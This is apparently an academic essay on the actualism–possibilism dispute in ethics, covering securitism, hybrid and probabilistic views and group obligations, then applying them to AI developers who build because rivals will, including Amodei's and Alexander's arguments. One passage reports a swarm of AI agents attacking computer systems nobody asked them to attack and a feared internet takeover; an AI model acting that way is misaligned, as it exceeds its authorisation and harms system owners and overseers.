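Vessel has two main objections to securitism. One is that it makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. A diligent professor has to agree to the review and then spend her weekend on it, while the unreliable professor only has to decline. The other is that under securitism, vice often goes unrecognized, because someone like the unreliable professor can do everything she ought to and still have an obvious fault. Portmore suggested that Vessel should instead compare people who would freely and knowingly act well with people who would freely and knowingly act badly. Vessel answers that being the first kind of person is more or less what being virtuous is.

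A better reply is that securitism excuses far fewer people than simple actualism does. It doesn't excuse the unwilling professor. It excuses only people like the unreliable professor, and securitists think she should treat the part of her future she can't now secure as she would treat somebody else's future. A doctor with a dependable nurse may have a duty to start a two-shot cure when a doctor with an undependable nurse does not, and nobody complains that the difference is unfair to the first doctor.

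Vessel could say that the nurse is another person, whereas the professor's laziness is her own. That seems right, but it is a reason to blame her for being lazy, and it doesn't follow that she ought to agree today. As with Gabi, securitists can blame her for the earlier choices that formed her character. If she made no such choices, they have to say that she did nothing wrong by declining, even though this left the student with a second-rate offer that she could have improved on. This is a problem for the view, though I think a smaller one than telling her to agree when the student's life depends on it.

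*Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2015), a later post on Chappell's blog, helps to explain why he distinguishes the unwilling professor from the unreliable one. Chappell agrees there with the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum that nobody can treat the outcome of her present deliberation as settled, but he again makes an exception for her future behavior. On this account, the unwilling professor can't cite her own bad faith as a reason to decline, because she is now deciding whether to act in bad faith. The exception does apply to the unreliable professor, because she isn't now making a lasting decision about what she will do next week.

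Vessel also asks whether someone can sincerely intend to write a review that she knows she won't write. Portmore thinks she can if she is irrational enough. The answer doesn't change the verdict on the unreliable professor, since she won't write the review whether or not she can intend to. It matters more for the unwilling professor, who also knows that she won't write the review. If knowing this made her unable to resolve to write it, writing it would no longer be an option for her. A securitist should presumably answer that she knows she won't write it only because she knows she is unwilling, so her knowledge is no evidence that she couldn't resolve otherwise.

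Jacob Ross defends a different version of securitism, partly because of cases like this one. Kidnappers are going to corrupt a woman who is now entirely good. The best she can secure today is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, although when the day comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's theory implies that she is now obligated to kill one person in five years, and that on the day she will be obligated to kill no one. Ross holds that at every moment an agent ought to do the best she can at that moment, holding fixed only what isn't up to her then, so his view never implies that the woman ought to kill anyone. Both versions imply that the unreliable professor ought to decline today and that, if she agrees anyway, she ought to write the review once she can make sure that she will.

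### Two "oughts"

Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, think that no theory of this kind with a single "ought" can avoid the excuse objection. They use a variant of the case of Gabi, who would spend $500 on herself tomorrow instead of saving three lives, whatever she intends today. In the variant, the three will die painlessly if she spends the money today and in agony if she spends it tomorrow. Spending it today is the best course she can now secure. So a securitist has to say that she is obligated to spend it today, even though she could keep the money overnight and then decide to save them.

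Their solution is a hybrid view with two "oughts". The first is possibilist and sets the standard for judging and blaming the agent. The second, used for making decisions, takes her failings into account and picks out the course that minimizes her wrongdoing given what she can make sure of now. Gabi should spend the money today, because otherwise three people will die in agony, but she can still be blamed for not saving them.

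Timmerman and Cohen reject the obvious hybrid, which gives everyone both an actualist obligation and a possibilist one. The two obligations would seem unrelated, and the actualist one would lead to the same conflicts as Jackson and Pargetter's theory. They deal with the conflicts by limiting the decision-making "ought" to what is under the agent's "intentional control", meaning what she would do if she formed some set of intentions she can form now. This is close to Portmore's idea of a securable course, which they allow readers to substitute. They then offer two ways of relating the "oughts".

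On the dual-obligation version, an agent has two kinds of moral obligation, synchronic and diachronic. Her synchronic obligation is to do the best thing now under her intentional control, given the character she actually has. Her diachronic obligation is what her synchronic obligation would have been if she had always fulfilled her past synchronic obligations and had the character that would have resulted. Only her character changes in this comparison, not her skills or capacities. The unreliable professor has a synchronic obligation to decline. If always doing what she ought would have made her someone who keeps her resolutions, she also has a diachronic obligation to agree and write the review. When the two obligations conflict, she should act on the synchronic one.

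In the simpler, single-obligation version, the professor's only moral obligation is to agree and write the review, because that is the best she can do. But she has most practical reason to decline, because declining is the least bad thing she can make sure of. So declining is morally wrong, but it is still what she should decide to do.

On both versions, the unwilling professor ought to agree to write the review and then write it, in every available sense of "ought", because writing it is under her intentional control.

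Timmerman and Cohen separate the versions by imagining an agent who suddenly comes into existence as an adult with a rotten character. She has no past, so she has never failed to do anything she ought to have done. On the dual-obligation version, her diachronic and synchronic obligations can't differ, and neither requires her to do the best she can if she can't secure it. On the single-obligation version, she is still obligated to do the best she can because, like anyone else, she can do it step by step.

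This matters for ordinary people too, since nobody chooses all of her own character. Suppose one professor became a procrastinator through years of neglecting her students, while another has always been one, however conscientiously she behaved. The dual-obligation version implies that only the neglectful professor has an obligation to write the review. This is attractive as an account of blame, but it seems less plausible as an account of what the professors owe the student, because the student needs the same thing from both.

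### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Timmerman (2019), in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, prefers the single-obligation version. He describes it using a distinction, common elsewhere in ethics, between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The two can differ. For example, someone might think that the right act is always the one with the best results, and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people calculate badly. Timmerman proposes a possibilist criterion of rightness and an actualist decision procedure.

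His example is Sally, who is in Gabi's position, except that she would spend the $500 on a concert ticket. Someone offers her a deal in which the profits will save two lives if she buys the ticket today. By the possibilist criterion, she ought to keep the money and save three people tomorrow, but by the actualist procedure she should take the deal, because otherwise she will save nobody.

This guidance is clearly usable in one sense, because when Sally asks what to do today, she gets one answer, which is to buy the ticket. That is more than she gets from Jackson and Pargetter's conflicting obligations or the possibilist's conditional one.

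When a criterion and a procedure conflict, it is normally because people lack information or make mistakes. However, Sally knows everything relevant, and the procedure still recommends an act that she knows is wrong. Suppose she says that she only wants to do what is right. Timmerman can truthfully reply that buying the ticket will prevent a worse wrong, but she might fairly ask why the criterion should matter to her today if she isn't supposed to act on it. The best answer is that it matters for other things, such as whether she should feel guilty or apologize, and whether she has reason to become less selfish.

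It also follows that Timmerman and a securitist would give Sally the same advice, though they disagree about whether she does wrong in following it. So the hybrid view is an advance in judging her but adds very little if we want to help her choose.

A more practical difficulty is that the procedure relies on Sally's judgment of what she can make sure of. If she is wrong, and a firm resolution today would have been enough to save all three, she will take the deal and one person will die unnecessarily. Wanting to buy concert tickets probably makes people worse judges of whether they could resist buying them. Securitism has the same weakness when someone uses it to make a decision, and neither view includes a test for whether a person can't make sure of something or just doesn't want to.

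### Probabilism

Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, reject the usual assumption that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do if she agreed. They think that acting freely means settling a question that was open until then. Suppose it is already true that she would freely skip the review if she agreed, and that she has agreed. Then it is already settled that she will skip it, so skipping it isn't up to her and she won't do it freely. They conclude that before a free choice there are no truths about which way it will or would go, only objective chances greater than 0 and less than 1.

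On their view, an agent ought to take whichever first step has the highest expected value. A step's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the professor would write the review if she agreed. On the earlier numbers, agreeing has an expected value of (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 0) = 1. Declining is worth 6, so she ought to decline. If the chance were 70 percent, agreeing would be worth 7, and she ought to agree.

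In general, she ought to agree if the chance of her writing the review is greater than

(middle − worst) / (best − worst),

where these are the values of the middle, worst and best outcomes. With values of 6, 0 and 10, the chance has to be above 60 percent. Now change the stakes. If agreeing and failing would lead to the student's suicide, and we set its value at −1,000, the chance has to be above about 99.6 percent. If instead declining were nearly as bad for the student as failing, and worth only 0.5, a chance above 5 percent would be enough.

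This fits how people tend to react to such cases. Cohen and Timmerman describe a doctor, Stella, who could cure Bob with two shots but might not give the second. If Bob can live with his illness and a single shot would kill him, most of us would want her to leave him alone. If the illness will kill him tomorrow anyway, most of us would want her to try. An actualist who is sure she would stop after one shot has to tell her not to start in either case, and a possibilist has to tell her to start in both. Probabilism can give a different answer in each case, because both the stakes and the odds count.

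It can also distinguish the two professors if we treat different decisions as different first steps. Suppose the unwilling professor would have a 90 percent chance of writing the review if she agreed and firmly resolved to write it, and a 10 percent chance if she agreed without resolving to. Agreeing with the resolution is then worth 9, which is better than declining. The resolution doesn't change the unreliable professor's chance of writing the review, so agreeing is worth 1 either way.

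Cohen and Timmerman count only the chances of what would happen after the professor takes the first step, not how likely she is to take it. A 95 percent chance that she will decline today may affect how much we blame her, but it gives her no reason to decline.

Probabilism still faces the excuse objection. Cohen and Timmerman reply that when Stella has no chance of giving the second shot, she is unable to give it, and nobody has an obligation to do what they can't do. But this reply doesn't cover a lazy professor with a 10 percent chance of writing the review, because she is able to write it. Probabilism tells her to decline and tells a diligent colleague with a 90 percent chance to agree, so Vessel's complaint about vice applies here too.

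Cohen and Timmerman's argument also relies on strong metaphysical assumptions. It requires that determinism is false, and that eternalism, the view that the future exists just as the past and present do, is false too. Philosophers who think that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it will not accept the argument. But someone can use the formula without these assumptions. If there is a fact about what the professor would do and she doesn't know it, she can put her own estimate of the chances into the formula. The result then concerns only her subjective obligation. Cohen and Timmerman think that if there are such facts, some hybrid view is the most plausible.

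### What to ask about a forecast

Suppose Procrastinate turns down the invitation and explains, "I'd never get round to it." To a securitist, this prediction is no reason to decline if she could make it false by deciding or arranging something today, even if it is accurate.

On the hybrid view, it also matters what she uses the forecast for. If no resolution would help, the forecast gives her a good reason to decline. But it doesn't show that she owed the student nothing better, and on the single-obligation version of the view, she can't use it to show that declining was right.

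A probabilist will weigh how likely she is to fail against what is at stake. "Never" is probably an exaggeration. If she has failed to deliver about half the reviews she agreed to write, she should still decline on the original numbers, which require a better than 60 percent chance that she will deliver. But she should agree if the student has nobody else to ask and a refusal would hurt the student almost as much as a broken promise.

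## When the conduct in question is other people's

Procrastinate's forecast is about herself, while the argument for building relies on a forecast that foreign governments won't sign and rival companies won't stop. The debate between actualists and possibilists doesn't carry over unchanged to this second forecast because, as Woodard pointed out, an ordinary possibilist takes other people's refusals as given, just as an actualist does. An ordinary possibilist therefore wouldn't reject the forecast merely because the others could cooperate.

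### Whose acts count as options

Possibilists define their view in terms of what one agent can do. If nothing a developer could do would get its rival to stop, then a world in which both stop is not accessible to that developer in Feldman's sense, even though the rival is free to stop. Zimmerman's appeal to what an agent can control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, leads to the same conclusion.

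This is an inference from Feldman's and Zimmerman's formulas, since neither was writing about rivals in these passages. But Feldman's reply to the argument from advice supports it, because he treats the professor's laziness as a fixed part of the friend's situation.

Possibilism still requires a developer to consider the best course it could carry out over several years, even if it wouldn't stick to that course. This might include lobbying for a treaty and sharing safety research. But the developer can evaluate the course by how its rivals would actually respond. If they would build risky AI whatever the developer does, a possibilist has no objection in principle to the developer counting on that.

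Possibilism about others, the view that a developer ought to act on what its rivals could do even if they won't, therefore needs a further claim. That claim might be that the developers together have an obligation to stop, or that each member of a group should do her part in the best thing the group could do. Someone can accept that a group has an obligation but deny that it requires anything of a member whose partners refuse.

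### Two careful developers

Suppose only two companies, A and B, can build risky AI, and each thinks it is the more careful one. Each estimates the risk of catastrophe as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| | The other stops | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer stops** | 1% | 20% |
| **This developer builds** | 10% | 15% |

If the other developer is going to stop, the first does better to stop too, because the risk is then 1% rather than 10%. If the other is going to build, the first does better to build, because the risk is then 15% rather than 20%. So there are two stable outcomes, both developers stopping or both building, in which neither thinks it could lower the risk by changing only its own choice.

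Suppose that both are building and neither can influence the other. Each estimates that the risk would be 20% if it stopped, so it continues. By its own estimates, each is doing what an actualist says it ought to do. Yet they are running a 15% risk when together they could have reduced it to 1%. A possibilist who takes the rival's conduct as given would not fault either of them.

Forecasts can keep the pair in the worse outcome. Let p be the chance that the rival builds, and suppose that a developer's own choice doesn't affect it. Building then carries an expected risk of 10 + 5p percent and stopping carries 1 + 19p percent, so building is less risky if p is above 9/14, or about 64%. Two developers who are each 70% sure that the other will build will therefore both build, and each will have been right about the other. If they had each been only 60% sure, both would have stopped. (The sum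 is different if stopping would itself lead the rival to stop.)

However, A and B can't both be right about who is more careful. If A is right, A building alone would carry a risk of 10%, and B raises it to 15% by joining in. If A stopped, B would do better to stop as well. So B objectively ought to stop whatever A does, and once B has stopped, A ought to stop too. On A's numbers, then, two developers who knew all the facts would not both go on building, and A and B each meet only their subjective obligation by doing so.

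It also matters why the risk is only 15% when both build. That figure is midway between 10% and 20%, which would make sense if each developer were equally likely to finish first and only the winner's care affected the risk. Then someone who thought A and B equally careful might put the risk at 15% whether one or both built, and so conclude that neither makes things safer by building alongside the other. This explanation also leaves out competition, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing involves giving up some safety for speed. If this pushed the risk with both building above 20%, each developer would do better to stop regardless of what its rival did, and only the 1% outcome would be stable.

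### The same trouble without a mistake

Regan (1980) shows in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* that a group can go wrong in this way even when, unlike in the case of A and B, nobody has the facts wrong. Whiff and Poof each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Neither can influence the other, and they agree on the values. Suppose that neither pushes. Whiff has done the best he could, since pushing alone would have produced 0, and the same is true of Poof. Both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better results. In a single choice like this one, act-utilitarianism is roughly equivalent to simple actualism.

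Regan's general conclusion is that the best joint result requires everyone to satisfy act-utilitarianism, but that this isn't sufficient. If one person could improve the outcome by changing only his own act, the group wasn't doing the best it could. But even when no one can do so, a better outcome may be possible if two people change their acts at once. The 15% and 1% outcomes both pass the act-utilitarian test, so actualism doesn't favor either one without a forecast of what others will do.

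One way to resist this is J. L. Mackie's argument that people of goodwill who understand the situation, and know this about each other, will act as if they had planned together. Regan agrees that it is obvious what Whiff and Poof should do, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious. According to act-utilitarianism, if Poof doesn't push, Whiff ought not to push either, however reasonable it was to expect Poof to push.

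Another suggestion is that the theory must require the same act of Whiff and Poof, since their positions are identical, and that pushing is the best act for both to do. Regan answers with a second pair of buttons. The result is worth 4 if exactly one of them pushes, 3 if both push, and 0 if neither does. Their positions are again identical, but the best result requires them to act differently.

A third suggestion, which Regan finds in Peter Singer, is to give each participant a share of what the group produces. If A and B each answered for half of the 15% risk, either could cut its share from 7.5% to zero by stopping, even though the total risk would then rise to 20% by the developer's own estimate. Regan's example involves a benefit worth 50 units that takes sixty people to produce, and fifty-nine are already committed. Jones could join them or do 1 unit of good elsewhere. His share as the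 sixtieth participant would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so by this method he should go elsewhere, and the 50 units would be lost. An agent who cares about results should look at the difference her act makes, which is the reasoning that leads A and B to continue and leaves the risk at 15%.

### How this differs from a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this view in order to reject it. In this model, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whether it expects its rival to hold back (4 instead of 3) or to race (2 instead of 0), so mutual racing is the only stable outcome.

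In the two-developer model, both developers want the lowest risk, so one that knew its rival had stopped would gain nothing by building. But neither is sure the other will stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, such assurance would make things worse in one respect, because a developer certain that its rival will hold back can race ahead without fear.

*Against racing to AGI* allows that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race. It finds that assumption implausible, and adds that a country can influence whether its opponent races. Its view is therefore closer to the two-developer model than to the dilemma. Whether the model or the dilemma fits a real company depends partly on what the company wants. A company that says it builds only because others will is describing itself as A or B. If it would build even after everyone else had stopped, for profit or military advantage, others'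 refusal to stop does not explain why it builds.

### What the two ought to do together

Many people will feel that if A and B both build, something has gone wrong beyond bad luck. Frank Jackson, Pargetter's co-author, defended a similar view in "Group Morality" (1987). Dietz, in *What We Together Ought to Do* (2016), quotes Jackson as saying that something wrong is "done" in his examples, and that it would be a mistake to think of them as natural misfortunes, like a flood. So if no individual has done the wrong, the group must have done it.

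Dietz argues for group obligations by eliminating the alternatives. He uses a case with the structure of Whiff and Poof, which he traces to a 1965 paper by Allan Gibbard. In one version, two industrialists could each release a chemical. If both do, global warming is reversed. If neither does, millions die. If only one does, the result is a catastrophe far worse than warming. Suppose both stubbornly refuse. Surely they should both have released it, and Dietz considers what this "should" could mean. It can't mean that each should release it regardless, because that would lead to disaster if the other refused. Nor is it enough that each should release it if the other does, since that doesn't explain what is wrong when neither does. Criticizing their characters seems to miss the point, because the complaint is about what they did. Calling the result unfortunate would suit an event that nobody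 controlled, but the two industrialists together control whether both release the chemical, even though neither does alone. Dietz concludes that the two of them together ought to release it.

Dietz makes a similar argument about harm. Two people shoot an innocent man. Either shot alone would have killed him, and each person would have fired whatever the other did. Neither makes a difference to whether the man dies, though together they kill him. Dietz thinks that as a group they had a strong reason not to. This case may be closer than the industrialists' to what troubles people about AI companies, since a company that builds exposes others to a risk and doesn't merely fail to produce a benefit.

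The usual objection is that an obligation needs someone to carry it out. A company has a board that can decide what the company ought to do and act on it, but two rival companies have no such body between them. Saying that "A and B" ought to stop therefore seems to place an obligation on something that can't act, and to break the rule that people are obligated to do only what they can do.

One reply is that a group can act without having a group mind. Jedenheim Edling treats a group action as a combination of individual actions, so A and B stop as a pair if each of them stops. The pair can certainly stop in this sense. But two strangers who each sneeze also perform a group action in this sense, so the definition doesn't yet show that the pair can have duties.

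Dietz's reply is more demanding. He limits his claims to sets of people who could act together by making a sincere agreement, trusting each other to keep it, and keeping it, even if they never have and never will. This limit seems reasonable. It includes two companies whose directors could meet next week. It is much less clear that all the companies and states that might build dangerous AI over the next twenty years form such a set, and the case for a joint obligation weakens as the set grows and its members have less reason to trust one another.

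Others think we don't need group obligations at all. *Cooperation, ‘Ought Morally’, and Principles of Moral Harmony* argues that cases where a group fails to do its best, even though each member does hers, give us no reason to abandon the theory that each person ought to do the best she can. A defender of that theory can say that it was always about individuals and was never meant to guarantee that groups succeed.

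### From the group to its members

Suppose A and B together ought to stop, but B is going to build. According to Jackson's principle, as Dietz reports it, if a group act is right and the group in fact performs it, then each member's part in it is right. Because B builds, the pair doesn't stop, so the principle has no implication about whether A ought to stop. This resembles Jackson and Pargetter's treatment of Procrastinate, who ought to agree and write the review, although it doesn't follow that she ought to agree.

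Dietz thinks even this is too strong. Suppose two people are on their way to rescue two strangers when one learns that her child is in danger. The pair may have most reason to save the strangers, but she ought to save her child. A government might similarly have duties to its own citizens that a group of governments doesn't share. Dietz therefore holds only that a member has *a* reason to do her part, and only if the group will act when she does.

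The principle also has a negative half, which causes trouble here. If a group has a reason not to do something, and will do it if a given member does her part, then that member has a reason not to do her part. A and B together have a reason not to build, and when B is building, they will both build if A does. So A seems to have a reason to stop, even though it thinks that stopping would raise the risk to 20%. Perhaps the pair's reason is only a reason to stop *rather than* build, and A can't bring about the joint stop by itself. Dietz leaves open whether such comparative reasons pass from groups to their members.

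Woodard goes further than Dietz. In the argument against possibilism, Woodard left open whether a member's partners must be willing to cooperate. According to Dietz, Woodard's book on cooperation says they need not be, and *Group-Based Reasons for Action* also defends this position. His main example is Bernard Williams's story of Jim, in which a captor called Pedro offers to free nineteen of his twenty captives if Jim shoots the other one. Jim seems to have some reason to refuse. Woodard explains this as a reason for Jim to play his part in the best thing that he and Pedro could do, which is for neither of them to shoot anyone.

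Dietz objects that if two people ought to paint a house and one of them walks off, the other has no reason at all to go on mixing the paint. Dietz also objects that a reason to do one's part with an unwilling partner might be too strong. Suppose two people can save a million lives if both do B and a hundred if both do A, while everyone dies if they choose differently. Suppose also that the strength of a reason matches the number of lives, and that a member's reason to do her part with an unwilling partner is a thousandth as strong as the group's. If her partner does A, she has a reason of strength 1,000 to do B and a reason of strength 100 to do A, which would imply that she ought to do B and let everyone die. Woodard could put a ceiling on such reasons, but Dietz thinks any particular ceiling would be arbitrary. This second objection doesn't show that such reasons don't exist, but it does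 show that anyone who wants to use them against a developer has to say how much extra risk they could justify.

Dietz also concludes that a group's general reasons to do good never change what its members ought to do, at least when the others are willing to agree to a plan. If someone's life depends on whether a woman joins a rescue, she already has her own reason to join, and adding the group's would count the same reason twice. Other collective reasons, such as the reason to keep a promise the group has made, can change what members ought to do. If Dietz is right, the claim that A and B together ought to stop is a fair criticism of the pair, but by itself it helps A very little in deciding what to do.

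### Regan's rule for individuals

Regan wanted a theory that each person could follow alone and that would still get Whiff and Poof to push. He calls it co-operative utilitarianism. In outline, each agent should do the following:

1. Be ready to take part in the best joint plan, whoever the other participants turn out to be.
2. Find out who else is willing to take part and understands the situation, including who the other willing people are.
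3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing people, given what the rest will do.
5. Carry out one's own part in that plan.

If A and B are both willing, the best plan is for both to stop, and each does so. If A is willing but B will build regardless, the group of willing people contains only A. The best plan for that group, at least by A's estimates, is to build, so A builds. Regan compares a lone cooperator to someone who volunteers for a lifeboat that takes two to launch, and who can only offer and stand ready. So when the rival is unwilling, Regan's rule gives the same result as actualism.

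Regan's rule differs from actualism when more than one person is willing to cooperate. Regan writes that act-utilitarians treat other people's behavior as on a par with "the winds and the tides". His rule divides other people into those who can join a plan and those whose conduct the planners have to work around. He proves that the people who satisfy it, however many they are, produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Act-utilitarianism doesn't guarantee this, as the example of Whiff and Poof shows. Regan also proves that no theory can guarantee it by specifying only which acts to do, so his rule also requires certain attitudes and beliefs. Two selfish people who both push because they have misjudged their own interests get the best result without cooperating.

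The requirement about beliefs matters a good deal for A and B. Suppose both would gladly stop, but each is convinced that the other wouldn't, so both build. An actualist can say that each responded correctly to what the other was doing. In Regan's full version of the rule, an agent starts by counting everyone as a possible partner and removes only those who are unwilling or mistaken. Two willing developers who both build cannot both have followed this rule correctly. So a developer that appeals to its rival's refusal must itself be willing to stop, and must be right that its rival is unwilling.

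The full rule is extremely complicated, since each agent has to check what the others believe about one another. Regan doesn't expect people to follow all of it in practice, although he thinks they may in effect do so in a case as simple as Whiff and Poof's. For harder cases he recommends roughly estimating how many people in each position are willing, predicting what the rest will do, and acting on the best plan for the willing ones. This shortcut will sometimes go wrong, as will any attempt to predict what governments will do.

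Dietz objects that Regan puts the fault in the wrong place. Suppose neither A nor B is willing to stop, and both build. Neither satisfies Regan's rule, because neither was ready to cooperate. But given that B was unwilling, building was the right thing for A to do, and the same holds for B. Dietz thinks they should not have built, and that criticizing their attitudes doesn't capture this. Regan can reply that his theory requires the attitude as well as the act, so each developer failed to meet a requirement. That seems a good enough answer for someone deciding how to judge A. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in the act of building will still want an obligation that A and B hold as a pair.

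Regan concedes that his rule can also require the impossible. Suppose Poof will become unwilling if Whiff believes Poof is willing, and willing if Whiff believes the opposite. Whiff then can't form a correct belief about Poof, so can't follow the rule. Regan thinks such cases are rare, but a company that took its rival's readiness to stop as a chance to get ahead would be partly like Poof. He considers counting anyone with this disposition as unwilling from the start, but worries that this would be unfair to a Poof who is in fact cooperating.

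## The case for building because others will build

Under Regan's rule, a developer that would gladly stop but correctly believes that its rivals wouldn't should build if building is the safest thing it can do without their cooperation. Dario Amodei describes his company, Anthropic, in roughly these terms. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar case for careful AI companies in general. Both would prefer cooperation but doubt that it will happen.

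### Amodei's argument

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he and his co-founders have worried since they started Anthropic that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or let authoritarian governments control it, and that rushing would be reckless. He wants a middle way, in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets its competitors to compete on safety.

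He doesn't think the danger is small. He was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thinks AI has begun to speed up the making of its own successors. In response he proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
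2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this raises legal problems and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

So the only step Anthropic takes alone is the one that doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei says that "pacing" means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

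In the same essay, Amodei warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called this fearmongering. Amodei's concern is partly about who would hold power, so it would remain even if Chinese developers were as careful about accidents as American ones. But it is a reason for democratic countries to stay ahead, and it isn't obviously a reason for any one company to build. If Anthropic alone stopped, other American companies would presumably continue and might well keep the lead. To defend Anthropic's own building, Amodei also has to claim that it matters which American company builds.

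Amodei makes that claim in his November essay. He thinks the chance that building AI leads to disaster depends on how developers act, though people sometimes talk as if it were fixed. It depends on what safeguards a developer adds, how carefully it trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He founded Anthropic believing that a company that did these things well could make the overall risk lower than it would be "if we didn't exist".

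Part of the reduction is supposed to come from other companies, through what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and it asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei reports that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for one company to influence another, but the evidence is his own observation, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

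He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. However, he admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds about the third reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

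On December 6 he restated the position in a social media post, saying that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should stop alone, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, "Çin de dahil olursa" yapay zekada duraklamayı destekleyebileceğini belirtti* (2026). Anthropic had already described his condition that a pause be global and verifiable in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company said that a real pause would need companies in several countries, notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify.

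Because he doubts that such a pause would happen or last, he puts more hope in a general slowdown. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists his proposed measures: national regulation, controls on chip exports, limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and quicker adoption of safeguards. In an optimistic scenario, he thinks these would gain one or two years for safety work. Several of them don't need China's consent. Export controls, in particular, are meant to slow Chinese developers, which in Amodei's view gives democratic countries room to slow down themselves.

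Anthropic has also slowed down a little without waiting for other developers. 杨 reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 employees into safety, alignment and monitoring. It is also trying a rule that a newly trained frontier model must wait 14 days before it can help develop the next one. Amodei evidently thinks some restraint is worthwhile even if rivals don't match it, but he objects to slowing down so much that less careful or authoritarian developers would take the lead.

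### Alexander's argument

Alexander published "Against SURA" around the beginning of November 2026. SURA is his name for a strategy he rejects, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he defines SURA as the idea that this strategy is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". SURA requires companies that take alignment seriously to stop, their employees to quit even if they work on safety, and countries that take alignment seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, regardless of what each expects others to do.

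His alternative combines Plan A, his label for plans that work toward a global pause, with Plan C, which covers everything people might do if there isn't one. He supports Plan A but, as Mowshowitz summarizes him, thinks that it probably won't happen and that in many of the futures that go well, Plan C worked. So in his view, people should push for Plan A while keeping Plan C ready.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, dislikes Plan C but describes it clearly. According to Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, it goes as follows:

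1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead as possible of those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves (if there is more than one of them).
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up.

This plan is more aggressive than Amodei's Race to the Top, since its first step is for careful companies to widen their lead, but it also includes some cooperation. In a later reply to Vitalik, Alexander calls a pause that includes governments his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies his second (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that the companies might fail to agree to pause.

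According to Alexander, SURA damages Plan C by removing careful people from the companies that would have to carry it out. Plan A needs public awareness, educated politicians and technology for verifying an agreement, while Plan C needs people inside AI companies who take alignment seriously. A campaign that persuades those people to quit may help Plan A, but if Plan A fails anyway, the companies still building AI will have fewer of them.

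Some made-up numbers show how much this depends on Plan C's prospects. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 50% under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 54%, and 45 points of that come from Plan C. If a SURA campaign raised the chance of a pause to 15% but cut the chance of survival under Plan C by a fifth, to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 47.5%. But if the chance of survival under Plan C were only 5% to begin with, and the campaign cut that by a fifth too, to 4%, the overall chance would rise from 13.5% to 16.9%.

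This is why Alexander says SURA makes more sense to someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless under Plan C. He says other beliefs could also support it, such as that racing is wrong in itself, that it uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause. He rejects the last of these and thinks SURA reduces the chance of Plan A too. If he is right, there is no trade-off. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with most of the post, thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a pause would be best but probably won't happen, so the fallback matters a lot.

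### The lesser evil

In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander denies that people who have tried their hardest to strike a bargain, and failed, should then press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He offers four comparisons:

- He thinks both major American parties are dishonest, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He wouldn't ask a Democratic candidate to drop out partway through a race and let the Republicans win.
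- War is evil, and countries should take extreme pains to avoid starting one. But he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army.
- He would like every country to sign a nuclear disarmament treaty, but he doesn't think one country should give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- He wishes nobody used Twitter, but he stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate public debate.

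In all of these cases, everyone would be better off if both sides withdrew, but the other side won't, and withdrawing alone would make things worse. The comparisons show that this pattern is familiar, and that most people don't think it is always wrong to take part in something they wish would end. They count against the view that if a practice is bad, that is always sufficient reason to leave it.

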